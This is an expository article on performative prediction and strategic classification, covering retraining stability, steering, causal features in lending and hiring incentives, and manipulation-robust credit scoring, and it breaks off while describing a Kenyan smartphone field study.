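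If a site starts with no promotion, average interest is 1, so the site sets θ to 1. Interest then rises to 1.25, so the site moves θ to 1.25, then to 1.3125, and settles at 4/3, where promotion and interest match. Its performative risk there is −8/9 (a negative loss is a profit). Substituting the average of z into the loss formula gives a performative risk of θ²/4 − θ. The optimum is θ = 2, where the risk is −1.

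If the site kept retraining, it would move away from the optimum. At θ = 2, average interest is 1.5, and on that data cutting promotion to 1.5 appears to improve the loss from −1 to −1.125. But interest falls to 1.375 after the cut, so the actual loss is about −0.94, worse than the original −1.

### When retraining settles

The main theorem in the 2020 paper depends on three numbers. The *sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly people respond, so that the data move by at most ε when θ changes by one unit. (The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average shift of points that turns one into the other.) The *strong convexity*, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The *smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change by one unit.

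If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 1/4. The stable model is 4/3, and the distance to it falls from 4/3 to 1/3, then to 1/12 and 1/48.

The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. The more sharply a loss curves, the less a given difference in slope shifts its lowest point, and here the shift is at most βεd/γ. Retraining moves each model to the lowest point of its loss, so one round multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

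Retraining may still settle when these conditions don't hold, but it isn't guaranteed to. If average interest were 1 + 1.5θ, the video site would raise its promotion from 1 to 2.5 to 4.75 and keep raising it without limit. Perdomo and colleagues also show that when the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, no matter how weakly people respond. The theorem also doesn't cover the bank's threshold, because a count of mistakes is not a smooth curve, so the bank could have many stable thresholds instead of one.

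Some problems have no stable model. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. If it is lower, they all take the road and cause a jam. An app that retrains on the latest day's traffic will alternate between forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent. The best it can do is forecast 50 per cent every day.

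*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, describes how economists in 1954 answered Morgenstern's doubts about such forecasts. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that some published forecast will come true as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. That condition fails when drivers all change their minds at 50 per cent, because the outcome jumps at that point.

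### Retraining on simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 real credit records, 45 per cent of them from people who had defaulted. They let simulated applicants change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Applicants shifted each feature in the direction that lowered their predicted risk, and shifted it further the more weight the model gave it. Their actual chance of default did not change, so all of this was gaming.

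Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining settled within a few rounds when ε, the strength of people's response to the model, was small, and failed to settle when it was large. The theorem's limit on ε seems stricter than necessary. Only one value they tried, ε = 0.01, met the condition for full retraining. They also tried updating the model one small step at a time, which has a stricter condition. No value they tried met that condition, yet the model still settled when ε was small.

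They added a penalty on large weights to give the loss enough curvature. A real bank could do the same. A heavier penalty raises γ, so retraining can converge even when people respond more strongly to the model, but the model fits the data less closely.

### Choosing among models at random

If ε is above γ/β, even finding a stable model may be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding one is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the designer choose at random among several models.

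Their result is about *online algorithms*, which update a model in rounds as new data arrive. An algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this difference small relative to the number of rounds, whatever the data. Common training methods, including retraining on all the data collected so far, have this property for suitable losses.

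Suppose a designer saves the model from each of T rounds and picks one at random for each person. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable, up to an error of regret divided by T. The mixture receives the same kind of data as the algorithm received during those rounds, and low regret means that no single model would have done much better on that data. The proof holds however people respond, even if their behaviour changes abruptly. It also holds when several designers affect the same people, or when people respond to all the models they have encountered, not just the latest.

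If the traffic app retrains on all past days instead of only the latest one, its forecasts run 100, 0, 50, 33, 50 and 40 per cent, and gradually approach 50. In lending, a drawback of choosing between models at random is that two identical applicants could be assessed by different models and get different decisions.

This makes stability much easier to achieve than it seemed from the 2020 theorem. But Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that a stable mixture, like a stable model, may perform badly.

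### When the stable model is the worst one

Now suppose that nobody is interested in cooking videos unless the site promotes them, and the average of z is 0.75θ. A site that starts with θ = 1 measures an average interest of 0.75 and cuts promotion to match. Interest falls again, the site cuts promotion to 0.5625, and promotion keeps shrinking towards zero. The theorem guarantees this outcome because ε is 0.75, which is below the limit of 1. At zero the site earns nothing, and any other amount of promotion would have been better, because the performative risk is −θ²/4. At θ = 2, for example, the loss would have been −1.

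The example is a case of a theorem that Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. The only stable model can also be the worst one, by an arbitrarily wide margin, even when the loss is sharply curved. In their family of examples, this happens whenever ε is above γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. When ε is between γ/(2β) and the full limit of γ/β, retraining in these examples is sure to end at the worst model.

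The 2020 paper proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the video site can choose any θ from 0 to 2, L is 2. In the first version of the example, the bound is then 1, and the two models are 2/3 apart. In the second version, the bound is 3, which adds no information because any two choices of θ are at most 2 apart.

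Miller and colleagues also propose ways to find the optimum directly. Performative risk is bowl-shaped when ε is at most γ/(2β) and loss is no higher on the data from a model halfway between two others than on an even mix of those two models' data. A designer can then search for the lowest point by trying small changes to the model. This is slow, so they propose a quicker method for when the data shift in proportion to θ. The designer deploys many randomly chosen models, measures how far each one shifts the data, and then calculates which model would do best given those shifts.

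In a rerun of the credit simulation, this method needed a few thousand samples, while the search by small changes had not finished after a million. Two methods that retrain in small steps ended up clearly less accurate, whether people responded very weakly (ε = 0.0001) or strongly (ε = 100). Miller and colleagues take the result for the weak response as further evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 bound, which suggests that stable and optimal models should be very close when people hardly respond. Perhaps the retraining methods were less accurate only because they learned slowly.

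The simulation also favours their method, because the simulated applicants respond in exactly the proportional way the method assumes. Real applicants may not, particularly if some can change their features more easily than others can. To measure how real applicants respond, a bank would have to judge them by randomly chosen rules.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the current data better, and *steering* means changing the data to something that gives a lower loss. In the first version of the video example, a site that moves from the stable model, 4/3, to the optimum, 2, promotes cooking videos more than current interest justifies. This would raise its loss by 2/9 if interest stayed the same. But the extra promotion raises interest, which lowers the loss by 3/9, so the loss falls by 1/9 overall.

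Steering can also reduce prediction error by making people more predictable. The 2020 paper has an example about a biased coin that can be adapted to lending. Suppose half of a bank's customers have a 60 per cent chance of default and the other half a 40 per cent chance when the bank treats them all alike. Customers with a high predicted risk pay more interest and therefore default more often, while those with a low predicted risk pay less and default less often. Suppose also that the real chance of default rises by one percentage point for every four points the bank's prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls at the same rate for predictions below 50 per cent.

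| Model | Predicted chance of default, riskier half | Real chance of default, riskier half | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The stable model predicts the real chances exactly. The optimal model exaggerates them, but its error is slightly lower because it pushes the real chances in both halves further from 50 per cent, where outcomes are hardest to predict. To get this improvement, the bank charges riskier customers higher interest, and more of them default.

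Requiring calibrated predictions would rule out this kind of exaggeration, but it wouldn't ensure a good model. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent chance of an outcome go on to have it. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studies predictions that affect outcomes but not features. He proves that a designer can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people respond, by randomising if necessary, but that these predictions can have the highest possible performative risk.

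Imagine a school in which every pupil's chance of graduating becomes whatever the school predicts. A prediction of 50 per cent for everyone is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who will graduate. The school makes no errors whether it predicts that everyone will fail or that everyone will graduate, so it can't use accuracy to choose between these outcomes. It has to decide which one it wants and build that preference into the loss.

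### Performative power

Some designers can steer much more than others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called *performative power*, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause with any action available to it. Under some conditions on the loss, a firm's gain from steering is at most a fixed multiple of its performative power. A firm with no performative power can only learn, much as a small seller has to accept the market price.

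In a simple model of firms whose users can change their features with some effort, a monopoly has the most power to steer users, because they will put in as much effort as the service is worth to them. The monopoly has less power when users have alternatives outside the market, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none. A firm has more power if it can tailor its predictions to individuals. If this carries over to credit, a lender that applicants cannot avoid can steer them more than one of many competing lenders can.

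Performative power, unlike most quantities in this theory, has been partly measured. Mendler-Dünner and others used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results, and found that consistently moving the top result down could distort its traffic by as much as 66 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this figure to estimate Google's power over a competing shopping service. They suppose that 80 per cent of the service's search visitors come from Google, that 70 per cent of those arrive while it ranks first or second, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than 66 per cent. Under these assumptions, Google could influence about 30 per cent of the service's traffic. Only the 66 per cent comes from the experiment, and the estimate doesn't show that Google has used this power.

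### Evidence from systems in use

Nearly all the evidence about retraining itself comes from simulations. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, who surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To create one, a bank would have to use many different models on real applicants and record how people responded to each. This would be expensive and perhaps unethical, and the data would still cover only the models it had tried. Most researchers instead take a real dataset and add an assumed response, as Perdomo and colleagues did.

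People also take time to respond, but the basic theory assumes that a model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that loan applicants may need years to learn how a model works and change their finances. Some later versions of the theory therefore let the data adjust only partly in each period. A bank can see an applicant's new features immediately, but it may wait years to learn whether her risk of default has changed too.

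Predictions that affect outcomes but not features are easier to study, and some of the clearest cases are medical. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works and draw their main examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably return soon after discharge, the hospital may arrange extra care that prevents it. A model retrained on these successes may underestimate the risk for similar patients who don't get the extra care. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the death will seem to confirm the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak cite evidence that such self-fulfilling expectations have affected survival in decisions about resuscitation. Lenders have a related problem. They see repayments only from people they approved, so each model determines which borrowers the next one can learn from.

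None of this shows where a lender's model would end up after many rounds of retraining. If the bank whose threshold rose gradually from 50 to 60 had to wait two years each round to see who defaulted, the rise would take twenty years. An AI developer updating a reward model can collect new data much sooner.

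## Features that cause the outcome and features that only accompany it

The simulated applicants in the retraining experiments changed their features without becoming better borrowers. Real applicants sometimes raise their scores by changing something that affects repayment, such as their income or debts, and then the bank gains too. Whether the bank gains depends largely on why each feature predicts repayment.

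A *causal graph* shows this with arrows that run from causes to effects. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, use a loan example that one can draw as

income → repayment ← family background → education.

Income is a *causal feature* in this graph because it affects repayment directly. Family background, which the bank can't see, affects both how much education an applicant gets and whether she repays, perhaps because relatives can help in a bad month. Education therefore predicts repayment without affecting it, which makes it a non-causal feature.

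Suppose half of all loan applicants come from well-off families. Of these, 80 per cent have a diploma, and 90 per cent repay whether or not they have one. In the other half, 20 per cent have a diploma and 70 per cent repay, again with or without one. Overall, 86 per cent of people with a diploma repay, compared with 74 per cent of people without one, so a bank has good reason to give points for diplomas. But if everyone without a diploma then takes a short course to get one, the bank will expect 86 per cent of applicants to repay, and only 80 per cent will, the same share as before. The bank will also lose its only clue to family background. If it had given points for income instead, and applicants had taken on extra shifts, more of them could have repaid.

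Real education is harder to classify because it may well raise people's incomes. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2020) lists it among the features that people can change to become more likely to repay. The two papers classify education differently, and no amount of data showing that educated people repay more often could establish which is right.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

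Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Their framework has two parts. The agent model describes what people do, and is the familiar best response. The causal model describes what the change does to her, by asking what her outcome would have been if she had changed those features and been the same person in every other way. They then define

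improvement from a rule = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

A rule *incentivises improvement* if this number is above zero. Otherwise they say that it incentivises gaming.

The main example is a software company that looks at applicants' contributions to open-source projects, which are programs that volunteers write and share. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants contribute, and 40 of those are skilled, compared with 10 of the other 50. The company's data would fit two explanations equally well. Contributing may teach people to program, in which case a rule that favours contributors could lead everybody to contribute and raise the number of skilled applicants from 50 to 80. Or people may contribute because they are already skilled, in which case the rule could still lead everybody to contribute, but the number of skilled applicants would stay at 50.

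A program that could design good incentives from such data could also discover causes. The company would enter how the variables go together and how much effort people need to change each one, and the program would return a rule that produces improvement or report that no such rule exists. To test whether contributing builds skill, the company would enter skill as the outcome and specify that changing contributions takes no effort and changing anything else takes far too much. If contributing builds skill, some rule will work and the program will find it. If skill only leads to contributing, changing contributions can't affect skill, so the program will report that no rule exists. Each test like this reveals the direction of one arrow in the graph, and enough of them reveal the direction of every arrow.

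Observational data do not generally reveal these directions, so no program could do this from such data alone. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect, which is true of a broad class of models. Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown the design problem to be impossible. Causal inference often succeeds, especially with experiments, but a designer who skips it is unlikely to get improvement.

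They prove a similar result about cost functions. Milli and colleagues' work on social burden assumed, roughly, that a change costs a person something if it makes her better qualified and is free otherwise. A designer who could build a cost function that correctly made this distinction would also learn which features are causal, because a feature that people can raise or lower for free must be non-causal.

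It is tempting to conclude that a designer should simply leave out non-causal features. But a rule that uses only a non-causal feature can still produce improvement. Suppose a bank scores applicants on nothing but a landlord's reference. The reference doesn't cause repayment, but if it is hard to forge, the easiest way to get a good one may be to manage money better. In Miller and colleagues' version, changing a causal feature by a and a non-causal one by b costs

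½(pa² + 2qab + rb²), with pr − q² = 1.

If the rule awards one point for each unit of b, the average outcome changes by −q. When q is −0.5, raising both features together takes less effort than raising them separately, and people's outcomes improve by half a unit. When q is 0.5, people lower the causal feature to make b easier to raise, and their outcomes get worse by half a unit. The designer therefore needs to know how people will respond to the rule as well as which features cause the outcome.

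### Which kinds of effort a rule can induce

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies a designer who already knows what every kind of effort achieves. In its classroom example, a teacher wants students to study and sees their test and homework scores. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score alone.

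If the grade depends only on the test, students cheat. If both scores count equally, they study, because an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds has the same effect, assuming that each further hour is as productive as the last. Studying is the slower way to raise either score, but students choose it because it raises both at once.

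If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no weights would get a student to study. The student could replace an hour of study with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, get the same scores, and have 0.2 hours left to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a designer can induce a form of effort exactly when no mixture of other activities produces equally good features for less effort. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the effort, a weighted sum can too, and that an efficient algorithm can find the weights.

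A review website could apply this by ranking restaurants on both ratings and number of visitors. An owner can raise one number by buying fake reviews or the other by paying people to visit, but better food raises both. Rules can also encourage behaviour that is neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's discussion of a model that predicts risks to children partly from their families' use of food stamps and public housing. She argues that parents who fear being labelled high-risk may avoid help they need.

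The teacher in this model knows exactly how much an hour of cheating achieves, and Miller and colleagues point out that this is itself causal knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to accept-or-reject decisions and to people who only partly understand the rule or the causal graph.

### Accuracy, improvement and learning the causes

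A designer who knows what causes the outcome still has to decide what the rule is for. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) separates three goals: predicting outcomes accurately after people have responded to the rule, improving those outcomes, and estimating what causes them. Its example is an invented car insurer for whom these goals conflict. The insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Defensive driving and the knowledge that comes with a motorcycle licence prevent accidents, while owning a car and driving a minivan don't.

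| Feature the insurer rewards | How customers respond | Effect on safety | Goal it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | They buy a new car and drive more carefully to protect it | +2 | Improvement |
| Driving a minivan | Some buy a minivan | 0 | Accuracy, since careful parents often drive one |
| Motorcycle licence | They learn to ride, understand motorcyclists better, and become more reckless | +1 − 2 = −1 | Estimating causes |

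In this example, drivers become less safe when the insurer rewards the causal feature and safer when it rewards a non-causal one. This happens because the insurer can't see defensive driving, which customers change as a side effect of everything else they do. If the insurer could observe it, a single rule that used each feature's true effect would predict accurately and be correct about causes, and customers' responses to it would not make them less safe on average.

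How useful the minivan is for prediction depends on how many people respond. Shavit and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a rule's error after people respond equals its error on the original population plus its error in predicting what the responses achieve, up to a constant. If few customers read the pricing rules, the minivan remains a good clue. If many do, the insurer will give discounts to people who bought a minivan only for the discount.

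They also found that experiments can get around the obstacle in Miller and colleagues' theorem. To find the rule that improves outcomes most, the insurer first rewards nothing and records the average accident rate. It then rewards one visible feature at a time and measures how outcomes change. The best rule weights each feature in proportion to the measured gain. In the example, the gains are 2, 0 and −1, so the insurer should reward car ownership and penalise motorcycle licences half as heavily. It doesn't need to know why this works, or even that defensive driving exists. It can run all the trials at once on separate groups of customers.

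The method assumes that outcomes are weighted sums of features and that new people arrive in every round. It also makes predictions worse during the trials, and the designer has to wait for outcomes in each round. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend it for outcomes that appear quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, and not for professional success.

A designer that has already changed its rule several times may be able to use those changes as experiments. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) treats each published rule as an *instrument*, something that changes people's features but affects their outcomes only through those features. If a bank gave more weight to savings in March than in February, and the applicants in both months were otherwise alike, any difference in repayment should come from how they responded to the rule. According to *Causal Strategic Classification*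 (2023), this technique and a related one that experiments as it goes work only for predicting a number, not for accept-or-reject decisions.

### When a rule based on causes makes no mistakes

Góis and colleagues show that a bank deciding whether to accept or reject loan applications can sometimes do best by ignoring non-causal features. In an example adapted from theirs, applicants' incomes are spread evenly between £0 and £40,000. Half of the applicants have relatives who would help in a bad month, and they can repay if they earn at least £10,000. The others need to earn at least £20,000. The range between £10,000 and £20,000 is the *ambiguous region*, where repayment depends on whether the applicant has such relatives, which the bank can't see.

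Suppose applicants will raise their incomes by up to £10,000 to get a loan, and the bank requires an income of £20,000. Applicants who start in the ambiguous region all raise their incomes to £20,000 and can then repay, with or without relatives to help. Those who start below £10,000 don't try to qualify, and the bank is right to reject them on their present incomes. The bank makes no mistakes, although it still doesn't know who has relatives to rely on.

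Góis and colleagues prove this in general. If people are willing to change their causal features by at least the widest gap between the ambiguous region and its safe upper edge, some rule that uses only those features makes no mistakes after they respond. The same rule stays perfect if they are willing to change them more. In the example, applicants willing to raise their incomes by £15,000 could reach the threshold from £5,000, and they too would be able to repay. Rules designed against gaming lack this advantage. The earlier bank's threshold of 70 was perfect only because applicants were willing to gain exactly 20 points. If they had been willing to gain 30, the bank would have approved people who could not repay.

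The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Causal features and the hidden variable completely determine the outcome, with no further element of chance.
- More of a causal feature never makes the outcome worse (or never makes it better, if the feature is something like debt), whatever the value of the hidden variable.
- Everyone in the ambiguous region can escape it with a limited amount of change.
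- People best respond, and the cost of a change is a standard measure of distance.

The bank also has to know the safe upper limit, and the applicant's income must actually rise and stay up. The result does not hold if an applicant takes a second job for the application and leaves it a month later.

If applicants will raise their incomes by no more than £4,000, the bank wrongly rejects those who have helpful relatives and start with incomes between £10,000 and £16,000, who make up 7.5 per cent of all applicants. Education then becomes useful again because it helps the bank identify who has such relatives. In Góis and colleagues' version of the example, the best straight-line rule uses both features until people are willing to change their incomes by about £6,700, then suddenly drops the non-causal one. That threshold is below the £10,000 the theorem requires, so the theorem's condition is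 sufficient but not always necessary.

A bank can decide every application correctly without producing the most improvement. Suppose an applicant earns £4,000 and has relatives who would help her. If the income threshold for a loan were £12,000, she would earn £8,000 more, get the loan and repay it. If the threshold were £20,000, she would do nothing, and the bank's rejection would count as correct because she couldn't repay the loan on £4,000.

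### What happens when chance plays a part

Repayment usually involves chance, and family background may matter at every level of income. Góis and colleagues also study this case, for a bank that trains its model on data from before anyone responded to it. A rule based on income alone loses whatever education reveals about family background, but this loss has a fixed upper limit. The rule also doesn't become outdated when people respond to it, because a given income still implies the same chance of repayment. A rule that also uses education starts with more information, but once people begin to collect diplomas, its predictions can become wrong by any amount.

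The phrase "any amount" partly reflects how the paper measures error, with a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. A bank that only counts bad decisions faces a more limited risk, as in the diploma example, where it expected 86 per cent of applicants to repay and 80 per cent did.

The better rule depends on which feature people can change more easily. In simulations, the rule that used both features did far worse than the causal rule when the non-causal feature was much easier to change, and slightly better when the causal feature was much easier to change. A bank that doesn't know which feature is easier to change therefore has a reason to prefer the causal rule, which may be slightly less accurate but avoids the risk of a large loss.

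### Whether applicants gain too

Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody's changes affect the outcome, and found that a designer who allows for gaming makes qualified people do more to be accepted. Góis and colleagues found the same conflict when applicants care only about getting a loan. A bank that anticipates their response becomes stricter, so fewer applicants get loans and the successful ones have to work harder.

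The conflict can disappear if applicants also care about what happens afterwards, since a person who gets a mortgage she can't afford may lose her home. Under the paper's conditions, applicants as a group gain from the stricter rule only if

loss from an unaffordable loan > (extra effort + value of lost approvals) ÷ (share who improve instead of gaming + share spared an unaffordable loan).

In the income example, a bank that uses both features and ignores how people will respond approves about 87 per cent of applicants, and 16 per cent of all applicants get loans they can't repay. The strict causal rule approves 75 per cent, all of whom can repay. Applicants are better off on average under the strict rule if the harm from an unaffordable loan is at least about 85 per cent of the benefit of getting a loan. The bank's and applicants' interests can therefore align even if a borrower who defaults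 is still slightly better off than someone who never got a loan. Some applicants still lose under the strict rule, such as the one on £4,000, who could have repaid a loan under an easier rule.

None of this is evidence about real borrowers. Góis and colleagues' main experiments use artificial data generated from the causal graph that the theory assumes. In a further set, they took real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, with age as the non-causal feature, but still generated the hidden variable and the repayments themselves. They explain that nobody can observe how the same real people would have turned out after responding to a different rule. The results matched the theory in both sets of experiments.

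### A causal feature can still be faked

Income causes repayment, but an applicant can write a false income on a form. Whether a feature causes the outcome is a separate question from whether people can fake its recorded value, though discussions of gaming often merge the two. The causal relationships in the table are assumptions made for illustration.

| | Record is hard to fake | Record is easy to fake |
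|---|---|---|
| **Causes the outcome** | Lending: income confirmed by the employer. Hiring: skill shown in a supervised work test | Lending: income the applicant states without proof. Hiring: experience claimed on a CV |
| **Only accompanies the outcome** | Lending: number of credit cards in a credit bureau's files. Hiring: a confirmed certificate in something the job doesn't need | Lending: claimed years at the current address. Hiring: hobbies listed on a CV |

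A lender can easily confirm that extra credit cards are real, but opening them to raise a score is still gaming, and better checks would not prevent it. Stated income is a good feature that the lender has measured badly. If a lender rewards it without checking, lying is usually easier than earning more, so better checks would solve that problem.

A causal graph can represent both problems if it treats true income and stated income as different variables. True income has arrows to both repayment and stated income, but stated income has no arrow to repayment. Stated income is therefore a non-causal feature, even though it sounds like a causal one. The guarantee in Góis and colleagues' theorem covers a bank that rewards true income, but not one that relies on an unchecked form.

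*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can raise the same score by manipulation, such as cheating in an exam, or by improvement, such as studying for it. Improvement is harder but tends to add more points. A firm that expects this, and acts only for its own benefit, sets a stricter threshold. Some people can no longer reach it by cheating, so more of the unqualified ones study instead. The numerical tests used data constructed from American credit score statistics and assumed how hard each option is and how much it raises the score, so they don't show how often real people would choose to improve.

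### The accuracy lost by dropping features

One objection to leaving out non-causal features is that they help predict outcomes, so a bank that drops them will approve more bad borrowers and reject more good ones. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on four public datasets. They sorted features into *improvable* ones, which people can change in a way that affects the outcome, *manipulable* ones, which people can change without affecting it, and *immutable* ones, such as age. Then they trained a standard model with and without the manipulable features, and simulated applicants who changed only those features.

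| What the model predicts | Error with all features, nobody responds | Error with all features, after manipulation | Error without manipulable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 29.5% | 34.7% | 29.7% |
| Credit risk, German loans | 30.9% | 39.3% | 36.1% |
| Income, from census data | 23.1% | 49.2% | 33.6% |
| Whether an email is spam | 7.1% | 38.9% | 10.2% |

If nobody responds, dropping the features barely lowers accuracy for credit card default, but lowers it by about 5 percentage points for the German loans and 10 for the census data. After manipulation, the smaller model is more accurate on all four datasets. The objection therefore holds when people don't react, but not when they react as strongly as these simulated people did. They all made their best possible manipulation, and Chen and colleagues assumed that manipulable features were easier to change than improvable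 ones. A real bank's applicants would probably react, but less strongly.

It also has more choices than keeping everything or dropping everything non-causal. These models kept immutable features, because nobody can game her age, although the law or fairness may be a reason not to use it. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the manipulable features and training the model to minimise

mistakes if people only manipulate + λ × share who would be rejected even after their best honest improvement,

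where λ sets how much the designer cares about giving people an honest route to acceptance. After manipulation, this method was more accurate than dropping the features on three of the four datasets. On the census data, for example, its error was 29.0 per cent instead of 33.6. On spam it did worse, at 14.7 per cent instead of 10.2. On the two credit datasets, it also allowed the largest share of unqualified people to gain acceptance by changing only improvable features, 55.5 and 53 per cent. This counts people whom the model would accept, and doesn't measure whether they would go on to repay.

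All these methods rely on the designer to sort the features correctly. In a test on artificial data, Chen and colleagues wrongly labelled one feature as manipulable when it affected the outcome. Dropping it along with the other features labelled manipulable raised the error from about 11 per cent to 36 per cent, before anyone had changed their features in response to the model.

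## Measuring how easily features are manipulated, and whether to disclose the rule

People can change almost any feature if they try hard enough, so sorting features into ones they can manipulate and ones they can't is crude. Sending more text messages is easier than getting more phone calls, for example, because other people have to make the calls. A designer who knew how hard each feature was to change could adjust its weight instead of just keeping or dropping it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* and tested it on smartphone owners in Kenya.

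### Why unequal ability does the damage

Their model has no cut-off. The decision is an amount, such as a credit limit, that rises steadily with the score, so everybody has a reason to gain a little more. Suppose the rule gives a feature the weight b. A person whose feature would naturally be x₀ chooses the x that maximises

bx − ½c(x − x₀)²,

where c sets her manipulation cost. The cost is quadratic, so each further unit is harder to gain than the last. One more unit brings her b and costs her c(x − x₀), and she stops when the two are equal. She therefore shifts the feature by b/c, the rule's weight divided by her own cost. If b is 2, someone with a c of 4 shifts by half a unit and someone with a c of 1 shifts by two units.

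If c is the same for everyone, gaming wastes people's effort but doesn't make predictions less accurate. Everyone's feature rises by b/c and everyone's score by b²/c, so the designer can subtract that constant. Raising the earlier bank's threshold from 50 to 70 was a correction of this kind. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) show in a simulation, in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, that when everyone is equally good at gaming, predictions stay just as accurate however easy gaming becomes.

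When c differs between people, no constant can correct the scores. A high value may belong to a good borrower or to someone who is good at gaming, and the designer can't tell which. Economists call such data *muddled*.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the target equals the natural value of the feature, which has a variance of 1. Suppose also that 1/c, a person's ease of manipulation, has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the target. The prediction then goes wrong in two ways. A weight below 1 understates real differences between people, which adds (1 − b)² to the average squared error. Gaming shifts each person's prediction by b²/c, and because 1/c varies, this adds b⁴. In total,

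error = (1 − b)² + b⁴.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 1 |
| Retrains until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.289 |

A designer who ignores gaming does no better than one who discards the feature. Retraining removes about two thirds of that error. In data produced under a weight of b, the feature has a variance of 1 + b², and the best-fitting weight is 1/(1 + b²). The weight starts at 1, moves to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73 with each retraining, and eventually settles at 0.68, the performatively stable value.

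The best weight is lower still, at 0.59, but a designer will find it hard to keep to. The new data at that weight make it look as if raising it to 0.74 would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258, but people would respond by gaming more, and the error would rise to 0.370. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, describe the same conflict between the policy a designer would commit to and the fixed point it would reach by repeatedly responding to the data. Committing means deliberately using the data less than they seem to justify. People also put about a quarter less effort into gaming at 0.59 than at 0.68.

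The example assumes that skill at gaming is unrelated to the target. If people who find a feature easy to change also tend to be better borrowers, perhaps because they are well organised, gaming is itself a sign of a good borrower, and the designer should give the feature more weight. If they tend to be worse borrowers, the designer should give it even less weight.

Gaming can do much more damage when a rule uses several features. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, half of the people find manipulation ten times harder than the other half. A standard rule has an average squared error of 0.25 before anyone responds to it and about 4,200 afterwards. Retraining alternates between two bad rules, whose errors are still roughly 8,400 and 1,100 after a thousand rounds. The *robust* rule, which accounts for gaming, has an error of 6.9. The researchers chose the numbers to make gaming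 very harmful. Even the robust rule is only moderately useful, because predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 10.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

All this requires a designer to know how hard it is for people to manipulate each feature, which the studies in earlier sections mostly assumed. Björkegren and colleagues measured it. They chose Kenya because lenders there already scored applicants on how they used their phones, and in 2018 about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this type. Borrowers had begun to game the scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

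The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 people and install an app that recorded calls, texts, battery use and over a thousand other measures of behaviour. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people instead. The average weekly payment was similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan, about $4.80.

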